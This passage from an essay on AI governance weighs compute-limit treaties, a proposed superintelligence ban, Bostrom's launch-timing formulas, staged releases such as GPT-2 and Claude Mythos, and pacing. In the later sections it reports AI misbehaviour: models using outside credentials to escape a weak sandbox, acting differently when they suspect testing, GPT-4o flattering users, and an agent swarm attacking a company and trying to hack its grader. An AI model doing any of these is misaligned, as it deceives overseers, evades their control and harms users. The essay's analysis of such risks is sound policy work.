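Yudkowsky and Soares think intelligence may have thresholds too. A human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, but only humans have gone to the moon. AI could cross a threshold when it gains some missing ability, such as long-term memory, or when AI systems become good enough to build better ones, which build better ones still. Nobody knows what made the difference in humans, so nobody can measure how far current AI is from a similar change. The human case is a single example, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that AI may not repeat it, since AI systems had some knowledge of language and science from the start. Their argument that superintelligence would be fatal doesn't depend on a sudden change, but one would leave less time to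 react.

### From not knowing to stopping

The argument for stopping early is that if nobody can locate the dangerous level, and going past it can't be undone, developers must stop while it is still implausible that they have crossed it. Unlike the self-torturer, a developer can usually return to an earlier checkpoint, but a system able to take control from people might prevent them from turning it off.

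In the earlier example, the first of thirty training steps has a one in thirty chance of crossing the dangerous level, so it is a bad bet if the harm is more than thirty times the benefit of the step. The harm of human extinction is far more than thirty times the benefit of a slightly better model. Each later step is a worse bet, because each safe step leaves fewer places where the dangerous level could be.

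Taken literally, though, this reasoning would have stopped AI research years ago, since nobody could completely rule out danger then either. A usable rule needs a capability level that people have good reason to think is safe. The best candidate is a level already in wide use, because experience with such models is stronger evidence than any test of a new model can provide. This level is much easier to find than the point where danger begins, but stopping there means giving up all progress between the two, including progress that would have been harmless.

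### A limit on training compute

MIRI's governance researchers have turned the view into a draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with three rules based on the total number of operations used in training:

- **Above 10²⁴ operations**, the coalition prohibits the training run.
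- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴**, a developer needs approval and the coalition monitors the run.
- **Below 10²²**, a developer needs no approval.

The ban would cover new models similar to ones that already exist, though people could keep using the existing ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. The limit is low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

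To enforce the limit, the coalition would find the world's AI chips and inspect how their owners use them. Nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. If each H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at half that speed, 16 of them would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

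However, a fixed compute limit becomes looser as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run at the limit after two years would match a run with the original methods that used 3 × 3 = 9 times as much compute, or 9 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about twice the compute used to train either model above. To keep the maximum ability constant, the coalition would have to lower the limit by the same factor, and small clusters would then reach it much sooner.

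| Years after the start | What a run at a fixed limit is worth by the original methods | Limit that keeps ability constant | Time for 16 H100s to reach the lowered limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 4 years |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ | 16 months |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 5 months |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²² | 18 days |
| 6 | 7.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 2 days |

After a little over four years, the lowered limit would fall below 10²², where the draft has no monitoring. If methods kept improving, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous.

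Even a wide margin in compute therefore lasts a fairly short time. Suppose that a dangerous model would take 10²⁷ operations by the original methods, a thousand times the limit. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a run at the fixed limit would reach that level after log₃(1,000), or about 6.3 years. Lowering the limit tenfold would add only 2.1 years. A single discovery can also use up much of the margin without warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

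As a remedy, Scher and colleagues propose restricting research as well as training, and letting the coalition change the limits later. If the restrictions slowed efficiency gains to 1.5-fold a year, the 6.3 years would become 17. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but think it unavoidable here. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs use only approved methods.

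This is probably the weakest part of the plan. Researchers can have ideas without the thousands of chips and large amounts of electricity that a data centre needs. The number of human researchers is also becoming a poor guide to how much research takes place. OpenAI's agents already complete nearly half of its research tasks of two to four hours, and the agreement would leave existing models running. Scher and colleagues recognise that once AI can automate much of AI development, limits on training will not be enough, and governments would also have to control how people use models. They give the need for these more invasive controls as a reason to stop soon.

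They don't expect the agreement to be adopted in the near future and suggest building up to it in stages. The philosopher Toby Ord is more hopeful. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, he called both a ban on superintelligence and a US–China treaty on it possible.

### A bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced an American version on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set rules and a process for reviewing models. A company that broke the law would face the "corporate death penalty", and a person would face up to 20 years in prison.

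*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system counts if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. It also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first definition is so broad that a lawyer could argue current models already meet it. The second sets a capability threshold but gives no test for it, and nobody could safely run the obvious test of letting a system try. The ban alone would therefore leave developers unsure where to stop. The pause on "advanced" AI would stop them early because it would begin without waiting for any test result, though the summary doesn't define "advanced".

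In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Senator Sanders's office described the bill as forthcoming. Common Dreams later reported that Sanders and Casar had introduced it in September, and Casar was still campaigning for it on 30 November.

### What happens when the pause ends

A common objection to early limits is that they lead to a burst of progress later. During a pause on large training runs, chips keep getting cheaper and researchers may keep finding better methods. When the limit is lifted, developers could use all of these improvements at once. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* calls this unused potential an overhang and compares two simple models of what happens after the limit ends.

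After a pause, ability quickly rises to where it would have been without the pause in the catch-up model, while in the resumption model it continues from where it stopped, at the old rate. If time horizons normally double every four months, a two-year pause prevents six doublings. When the pause ends, the catch-up model predicts a 64-fold rise in a very short time, perhaps a single training run, and the resumption model predicts no jump. If developers recover half the lost doublings, the jump is eightfold.

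AI Impacts thinks the truth lies somewhere between the two models but doesn't know where. Full catch-up is unlikely because developers learn from each run how to do the next, larger one. A pause would also reduce the money, data and skilled staff that AI products bring in. A jump happens only if the limit ends suddenly or developers evade it, so AI Impacts suggests raising a ceiling gradually instead of letting it expire. Even then, developers who caught up fully over the next two years would double the horizon every two months, twice the old pace. Restricting research would shrink the part of the overhang that comes from better methods, but not the part that comes from a growing stock of chips.

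Critics also warn that whoever pauses loses their lead. According to Scher and colleagues, a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else did. A country that stopped early by itself would use up its lead long before danger was close, which is when a surgical pause would use it. This is a strong objection to stopping alone. Scher and colleagues accept it, which is why their agreement has to be global.

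The two objections partly conflict. An overhang is a danger only if a paused developer can quickly catch up to where it would have been, and in that case it regains most of its lead. A critic who expects both harms in full needs to explain why rivals would benefit from the pause and the paused developer would not. Even a temporary loss of the lead could be decisive, though, if a rival crossed the dangerous level first.

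### Whether early time is worth less

The surgical pause assumes that safety researchers learn more from stronger models. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues that before AGI exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can study it directly and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns.

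Scher and colleagues reply that an early AGI may not be good enough to solve the problem, and that a stronger one would be more dangerous to build. An AGI's help is also hard to use safely unless people can already trust or control it. Researchers also have problems to study at the present level. Developers still can't reliably stop users from bypassing their models' safeguards, or stop the models from lying and cheating on tasks. If problems this basic are unsolved, much of the time in an early pause would be useful. Bostrom may still be right that each month of a later pause would be more productive, but a developer can use that time only if it knows when to stop.

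He also fears that a temporary pause would become permanent. People tend to give far more weight to immediate downsides than to distant ones, so each time the restart date arrived, leaders might prefer to wait a little longer. New leaders could also take over, with their own reasons for delay. Under a tightly enforced global ban, development couldn't continue anywhere else.

Scher and colleagues intend a long but temporary halt, potentially lasting decades. They suggest lifting the restrictions once safety researchers have a record of success spanning years, experts agree that the researchers' methods work on superintelligence, and a globally monitored project is ready to proceed carefully. These conditions are about as vague as the companies' promises to stop at "unacceptable" risk. If people stop early, they don't have to find the point where danger begins, but they must later decide when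 it is safe to resume without having built the systems whose safety they are judging.

### Formal models of when to stop

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Acemoglu and Lensman model how quickly to adopt a technology that raises productivity in many sectors but may cause serious harm, while society learns about the risk over time. In their model, the best policy is gradual adoption, typically slow at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. These results favour caution at the start, but they concern how widely to use a technology rather than whether to build it. They also depend on society learning about the risk in time, which Yudkowsky doubts will happen.

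In his paper, Bostrom considers when to launch superintelligence, counting only the interests of people alive now. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without it and 1,400 with it, the life expectancy if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. He also assumes that a failed launch kills everyone. If the only options are to launch now or never, launching gives a longer expected life whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the chance of failure, so any risk below about 97 per cent is acceptable. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33 per cent.

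Waiting can be better if safety research lowers the risk. Let p₀ be the risk today and r the rate at which it falls, and let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). The launch date that gives the longest expected life is:

t* = (1/r) · ln(p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁))

By then the risk has fallen to:

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Today's risk does not appear in the second formula. It affects how long people should wait, but not how much risk they should accept at the end. The table gives some of the delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and adds the accepted risk, calculated from the formula.

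| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% | Risk accepted after a wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.0% |

A 19 per cent chance of human extinction, which most people would not call acceptable, is acceptable in this calculation because everyone alive will otherwise die within decades and because the calculation excludes people not yet born. Bostrom left the interests of future generations for later work, and he notes that his 2003 paper showed that very long delays can in theory be best when those generations are counted.

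*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) instead weighs the risk from superintelligence against the other threats to humanity that build up during a delay. If those threats amount to 0.1 per cent a year and safety research lowers the AI risk by 10 per cent a year, putting 0.001 for m₀ and zero for m₁ in the formula gives an acceptable risk of about 0.9 per cent instead of 19. Starting from a 20 per cent risk, the best delay is then 29 years instead of 8 months. Whether future people count therefore affects the delay far more than most disputes about AI do. But Binder was surprised how easily risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble, so even this approach doesn't support a permanent ban.

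The results also depend on how people value time. With a 3 per cent yearly discount on future life, an initial risk of 50 per cent that falls by 1 per cent a year justifies a delay of 29 years instead of none. The mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the whole approach and, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper's accelerationism abhorrent in the present circumstances. Bostrom notes that the risk could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, the launch-or-never calculation would justify a launch certain to kill 96 per cent of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, which hardly anyone would accept.

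In Bostrom's more detailed models, where safety research speeds up once AGI exists, the best strategy is often to move quickly to AGI and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. This strategy is close to the surgical pause, and it assumes that a developer can recognise the system when it arrives and study it safely before launch. Bostrom grants that there may be no single moment of launch, but expects the same considerations to apply to a gradual process. The late pause would never happen if the system escaped during training or developers passed the dangerous level without noticing. In those cases, researchers could make the safety gains only by stopping earlier.

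## Releasing the model in small steps

Staged release lets a developer learn from experience instead of committing to a late pause or an early stop. The developer releases a slightly better system, watches how people use it, fixes what goes wrong, and then decides whether to take the next step.

In April 2023, a month after the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's president and co-founder Greg Brockman suggested releasing models in very small steps. He said a developer can easily produce a continuum of gradually better AIs by deploying successive checkpoints of one training run, which would replace OpenAI's practice of infrequent major upgrades. Brockman called this a safety opportunity because early and frequent contact with the real world helps people notice when their predictions about a technology are wrong. A video commentary, *GPT 5 Will be Released 'Incrementally'*, interprets the proposal as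 a GPT-4.2 followed by a GPT-4.3, though Brockman named no versions. It includes a clip of the researcher Sébastien Bubeck, who had access to GPT-4 for months while OpenAI was still training it. Bubeck repeatedly asked the model to draw a unicorn in code and saw the drawings improve, as the public would have under Brockman's proposal.

The case for releasing a model in small steps is strong if ability rises continuously, an assumption that later sections examine. Each new checkpoint would then differ little from one that people had already used for weeks, and the behaviour of a nearly identical model in real use is better evidence than most tests. A mistake should also do limited harm, because if the last checkpoint was tolerable and the next is only slightly more capable, the first sign of trouble should be fairly small, and the developer can go back to the earlier checkpoint.

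Small releases may also be the only way to answer some questions. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argues that it may be impossible to get solid evidence on how much AI helps someone make weapons until systems that clearly pose the risk exist. He therefore wants companies to publish safety rules early and revise them often, as they do with products. Frequent small releases would give them more evidence for each revision.

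But this assumes that harm grows gradually with ability, and that somebody notices it before the next step. If a small gain in ability can have a sudden large effect, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with nuclear fission, there might be no chance to recover from the first mistake.

### Ability, audience and function

A developer can stage a release by capability, by audience or by function. Staging by capability means releasing weaker models before stronger ones, as Brockman proposed. Staging by audience means giving a model to a few users first and more later. Staging by function means letting everyone use the model while blocking some uses, such as writing programs that break into other people's computers.

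Staged release measures protect against different things. Withholding a stronger model limits what anyone outside the company can do. Restricting the audience relies on the developer having chosen trustworthy users, and blocking functions relies on the developer's filters.

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Solaiman describes staged release as releasing a model gradually over a predetermined period, with time between stages to monitor malicious users and study possible harms. Stages have no standard length. Solaiman notes that substantial research on social effects generally takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years.

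### GPT-2, the first full trial

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only the smallest of four sizes, because it feared that people would misuse the largest. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought this was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt. In May, OpenAI switched to what it called a staged release and published the second-smallest size.

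| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Size relative to the previous stage | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – | – |
| May | 355 million | 2.9 times | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 2.2 times | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 2.0 times | 6.91 |

OpenAI's report on the trial, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), says the gaps between releases were meant to allow time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. Four universities helped, including Cornell, where researchers asked people how credible they found GPT-2's text. Their answers produced the scores in the table. In an earlier Cornell experiment, which OpenAI cited in August, 72 per cent of one group judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles. A person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples,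 as a propagandist would. The University of Oregon developed tests for bias, and the University of Texas studied whether software could still detect GPT-2's text after someone had trained the model further on a particular subject.

Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on texts from four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and found that it could produce propaganda for them. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the largest model's output. That was too low for use by itself, since the company had estimated in August that a working system would probably need at least 99.9 per cent accuracy. Suppose GPT-2 wrote 100 of 10,000 texts and people wrote the rest, and the detector is right 95 per cent of the time about each group. It finds 95 of GPT-2's texts but also flags 495 texts by people, so about five out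 of six flagged texts are false alarms.

OpenAI released the largest model in November. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. It also said Cornell's results made it more inclined to release the model, because the largest model's text was only slightly more credible than the previous model's. But the size of the increase depended on the baseline. It was 0.19 points over the previous model and 0.84 points over the model released in May, and OpenAI itself called the larger increase significant.

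The trial showed that a developer can hold to a schedule for nine months and do useful research between stages. It is weaker evidence that staging can stop a dangerous release. In August, OpenAI wrote that a partner's findings or malicious use could change its plans, but neither did, so the trial didn't show how OpenAI would have reacted to bad news. Other groups had also released larger language models before November, so holding back the last GPT-2 model would have achieved little by then. OpenAI released it partly to give other developers an example of a complete staged release.

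GPT-2's release also differed from Brockman's later proposal in that the four sizes were separate models, and OpenAI had trained the largest before it released the smallest. Staging the release therefore slowed public access to GPT-2 but did not limit training.

### Mythos Preview, Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released its most capable model of spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, in stages by audience. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes a bigger jump in ability than in most earlier releases. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The same skill is useful for repairing software, so on 7 April Anthropic gave the model to organisations that maintain important software and restricted them to cybersecurity work. The company's written safety policy did not require this limited release. Its staff decided on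 it after seeing what the model could do, and a developer relying on the written rules alone might have released the model to everyone.

The aim was to give defenders a head start. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the page for the restricted programme, lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among its launch partners, along with more than 40 further organisations. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The restrictions then loosened in steps:

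| 2026 | Who had access to what |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations could use Mythos Preview |
| Early June | Anthropic expanded the programme to about 200 partners in more than 15 countries |
| 9 June | Everyone could use Fable 5, and partners could use Mythos 5 |
| Later in June | Nobody outside Anthropic had normal access, after the US government imposed export controls |
| By 1 July | Fable 5 returned with a new safeguard, and Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
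| 9 November | Everyone could use Fable 5.2, and vetted organisations could use Mythos 5.2 |

Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) quotes Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks as saying that a capability "barely moves the needle for the industry" when only 200 organisations have it. Restricting access protects everyone from attackers but leaves most defenders without the tool. Defenders also need a new head start with each stronger model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) cites Brian Grinstead of Mozilla, who said that each round of checking the Firefox browser with newer Claude models had left fewer and subtler bugs. Even so, Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results on Mozilla's measures of bug discovery.

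Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. For Fable 5, Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or about copying the model by training another on its answers. When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic set the classifiers to be overcautious, but they still flagged requests in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Anthropic gave cybersecurity partners Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. It also planned a version for selected biologists with the biology safeguards lifted and the cybersecurity ones in place, a plan that combines staging by audience with staging by function.

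Participants in an outside bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours attacking the filters without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that gets round the safeguards on any subject, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one. After the launch, the US government imposed the export controls in response to a jailbreak technique. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the new classifier blocks that technique in over 99 per cent of cases. If 1 per cent of attempts still succeeded, independently of one another, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The developer therefore also has to notice repeated attempts, and Anthropic now keeps records of all use of these models for 30 days.

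By November, Anthropic had narrowed the restrictions. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the safeguards equally robust. Organisations could now apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

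The time between versions also let Anthropic work on the models' tendency to reach outside their sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. In tests covering more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weak sandbox, Mythos 5 used outside files or credentials in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. However, the 5.2 models also voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic admits that this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict, and some of the improvement may have occurred because the models suspected they were being watched. Evidence from actual use becomes more valuable as models get better at recognising tests.

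Staging by function works only for dangers that the developer has listed, and better filters can't change that. Nine weeks after Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, the public got abilities at that model's level outside the blocked fields. Fable 5's classifiers don't cover AI research, so they do nothing about the danger of AI speeding up its own development.

### Tiers set by an outside body

Anthropic chose its partners and safeguards itself, in consultation with the US government. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would give such decisions to independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes. They propose three tiers:

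- **AI for Learning** covers deliberately limited models, which anyone may download and use anonymously.
- **AI for Exploration** covers stronger models for research and business, with registration and identity checks that tighten as ability rises.
- **Frontier AI** covers the most capable models, which only vetted organisations may use, through an interface that records what they do.

A model's tier depends on its capability, how independently it can act, the field where people will use it, and its intended purpose together with its safety record. The model goes in the highest tier that any of these indicates, so a developer can't get a powerful model into the lowest tier by calling it educational. Toh and Jain also want a ceiling above which nobody should build or deploy a system.

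Someone still has to decide where each tier begins, which raises the same problems as setting a capability threshold. But a mistake is less serious, because a model placed one tier too high loses some of its users, while a capability threshold set too low could halt a whole training run.

Outside testing can be staged too. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes three levels of access for independent testers, based on the European Union's Code of Practice. The lowest level, where testers can only use the model and receive minimal information about it, might be enough for a minor update. A release with a significant jump in capability might call for deeper access and substantial information.

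This is sensible for a single update but could fail over a long series. Every release is a minor update under Brockman's proposal, so outsiders might never test any checkpoint thoroughly, however much the model had improved in total. The remedy is to compare each release with the last thoroughly tested model instead of the last release. If a full evaluation is due whenever the time horizon has doubled since the previous one, and each release lengthens the horizon by 30 per cent, every third checkpoint gets a full evaluation, because 1.3³ is about 2.2.

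### A fault that only release exposed

An update to ChatGPT in April 2025 showed that a developer can learn a lot from releasing a model, but that a small first stage can badly mislead the developer. OpenAI began rolling out a new version of its GPT-4o model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

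OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why nobody caught the problem earlier. The company's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the results of its other tests generally looked good. A small group of users had tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI put more weight on the users' reactions and launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

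Supporters of staging can point out that real use exposed the fault within three days and that OpenAI could reverse the release. But the update had already passed one stage, a small trial in which OpenAI measured whether people liked the model, and people often like flattery. A stage can reveal only the problems that the developer measures or somebody reports.

The update also shows that a model's behaviour can change a lot when its ability changes only a little. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately, including one that rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. Together, they weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy. OpenAI concluded that no launch is small. It promised to treat faults like this as reasons to block a release even when the metrics look good, and considered adding an early trial for volunteers.

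### How a checkpoint scheme would run

To carry out Brockman's proposal, a developer would save a checkpoint at an agreed point in training and anneal a copy of it as a separate branch. Annealing means lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each training step shifts the parameters. Developers usually keep this rate fairly high for much of a run and lower it towards the end. The lower rate lets the parameters settle instead of overshooting their best values, and the loss can fall noticeably in a short time. A checkpoint from the middle of a run has not been annealed, so testing it as it is would understate what anyone with a copy could soon get out of it.

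Finishing every checkpoint takes extra compute. If each branch takes a tenth of the compute that the main run has used by that point, eight evenly spaced branches together take 45 per cent as much compute as the whole main run. The developer would have needed the last branch anyway, and it takes 10 per cent, so the extra compute is 35 per cent.

The developer then gives the branch its later training, including reinforcement learning and training to refuse harmful requests, and tests the result. Anthropic already saves snapshots of its models during training but mostly reports tests of the final one. With staged releases, every released version would need its own tests. Much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, so the developer should also release checkpoints from that stage. Otherwise, most of the gain could still arrive in one step.

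The developer would first give a small group access to the model on its own servers, then widen access. While people use the model, the developer would watch for warning signs chosen beforehand, such as attempts to get around the safeguards, reports from users, or attacks carried out with the model's help. It would then decide whether to continue training, repair the model or return to the previous checkpoint. Like the self-torturer, the developer should decide in advance how much total change it will accept.

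### The cost in time

Suppose a developer divides a run into eight checkpoints and watches each one for four weeks before training further. This adds 32 weeks, or more than seven months. A rival working at Anthropic's pace between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 would release about three models in that time. If the developer started three months ahead, it would finish more than four months behind.

The developer can save time by taking larger steps. The table assumes that the finished model has eight times the time horizon of its predecessor.

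| Checkpoints | Rise in time horizon at each step | Time spent watching |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8-fold | 8 weeks |
| 4 | 1.7-fold | 16 weeks |
| 8 | 1.3-fold | 32 weeks |
| 16 | 1.14-fold | 64 weeks |

With eight checkpoints, each step is well within METR's margin of error, so the developer would have to rely on what it saw when people used the model. Four weeks may be too short for that. The stages of GPT-2's release lasted about three months each, and eight stages of that length would take two years.

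A faster version lets training continue while the public uses the last checkpoint. If training from one checkpoint to the next takes at least four weeks, only the final observation period adds to the schedule, and the delay falls from 32 weeks to four. But the developer then always holds a stronger model than the one it is learning about. Limiting training to one checkpoint ahead of the public release would keep that gap small. The full version is realistic mainly if competitors accept the same schedule, a limitation it shares with Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing.

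### Where small steps can fail

A developer can correct a release only if it keeps control of the model. According to Toh and Jain, a developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor use, limit it, cut off a user, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. It loses all of these options once it publishes the weights (the model's parameters). Other people can then cheaply remove the safety training. Toh and Jain cite researchers who did this to Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing. Tests of the original model therefore reveal little about the altered copies.

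The GPT-4o update and Fable 5 ran on their developers' servers, so the developers could withdraw them. OpenAI could not have taken back any size of GPT-2 after publishing its weights. Weights can also get out before a developer plans to release them. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, intending to publish the weights later, but Solaiman reports that they leaked after 12 days. A checkpoint scheme therefore needs good enough security before each stage, because the developer can't reverse a stage once the weights have been stolen.

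Developers may also discover misuse too late. If attackers need three months to prepare an attack with a new model, a developer that releases a checkpoint every four weeks will have released three more by the time the attack happens. Sycophancy was easy to spot because it showed in ordinary conversations, but someone who uses a model to plan a crime has good reason to hide it.

Rare harms are especially hard to detect when few people use a model. If 10,000 people use it and none of them comes to a certain kind of harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. Among 500 million users, that would be 150,000 people. The first users may also differ from later ones. Anthropic's partners were defenders with a reputation to protect, so Anthropic could learn little from their behaviour about what criminals would do with the same model. Choosing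 safe users makes a stage safer but less informative about misuse, a trade-off developers can't fully avoid.

Another worry is that people get used to gradual change. A big jump like Mythos Preview attracts attention from governments and the press, while eight small ones might attract very little. Mowshowitz, who reviews AI companies' safety documents, begins *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) by explaining that he has done so many reviews that he now focuses on what is new. This is a reasonable way to save time, but if everyone reads only about the latest changes, nobody is looking at how much has changed in total. Brockman's argument supports the opposite view, since people who use each checkpoint have more chances to notice that AI is improving. Regular reports comparing each model with one from a year or two earlier would help people see the total change.

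Release can also encourage competitors. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of the largest original. OpenAI had not yet published the largest GPT-2, so its announcement and paper were enough to help others follow. Withholding a model that everyone knows about therefore offers limited protection. But OpenAI's example also encouraged caution. Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington adopted similar staged releases, and by August nobody had published a language model of GPT-2's full size. Rivals can also learn from a hosted model's answers, which is why Anthropic uses classifiers to look for attempts to copy Fable.

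The most serious limitation is that a developer's own staff use a model before anyone else does. Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available inside the company on 24 February, six weeks before outside partners received it. The company was concerned enough to hold a 24-hour review first, its first such review. Early versions still took some problematic actions, and internal use revealed faults in the company's safety procedures. Internal use is therefore a separate stage, in which the model may have access to the company's systems while outsiders know little about it.

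A slow public release does little to keep a model from helping to build its successor, since that work can begin on the first day employees have access. A developer could stage internal use as well, starting with a few employees and a model that can't reach important systems. Some proposals for pacing would also add waiting periods before internal use begins.

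## Limiting the pace instead of choosing a point

A developer that can't tell which step is dangerous can still slow down, which leaves more time after each step to study the model and fix its faults.

Limiting the pace helps whichever capability level turns out to be dangerous. Suppose safety researchers need eight months to study a fault in current models and build a safeguard against it. If time horizons double every four months, the safeguard will have to work on models with four times the horizon of those they studied. If horizons double every eight months, the new models will have only twice the horizon. A safety buffer also lasts twice as long at half the pace, so the same test gives twice as much warning.

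However, models that improve slowly can still reach the dangerous level. Pacing lowers the risk only if people use the extra time well and safety work doesn't slow down too. If Bostrom is right that safety researchers learn more from stronger models, a pace limit should not delay their access to those models.

### From small scale-ups to a slower frontier

In 2023 Karnofsky pictured AI development as a series of small scale-ups, each followed by a pause. Nobody would have to show that a particular model is dangerous before work stopped. People would still have to decide how large each scale-up could be and when each pause should end.

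Employees of AI companies took up the idea of a slower pace in a July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. That September, Amodei (2026) linked to the letter in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued that developers must improve their models' abilities more slowly. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to act coherently or to deceive anyone in a significant way. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from today's models about what can go wrong, and he believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The case for a surgical pause rests on the same reasoning, but Amodei uses it to argue for slower progress and rejects a halt.

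Two developments changed Amodei's mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. If this continues until AI systems build their successors with little or no human work, the result is recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm that is more capable but no better aligned could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

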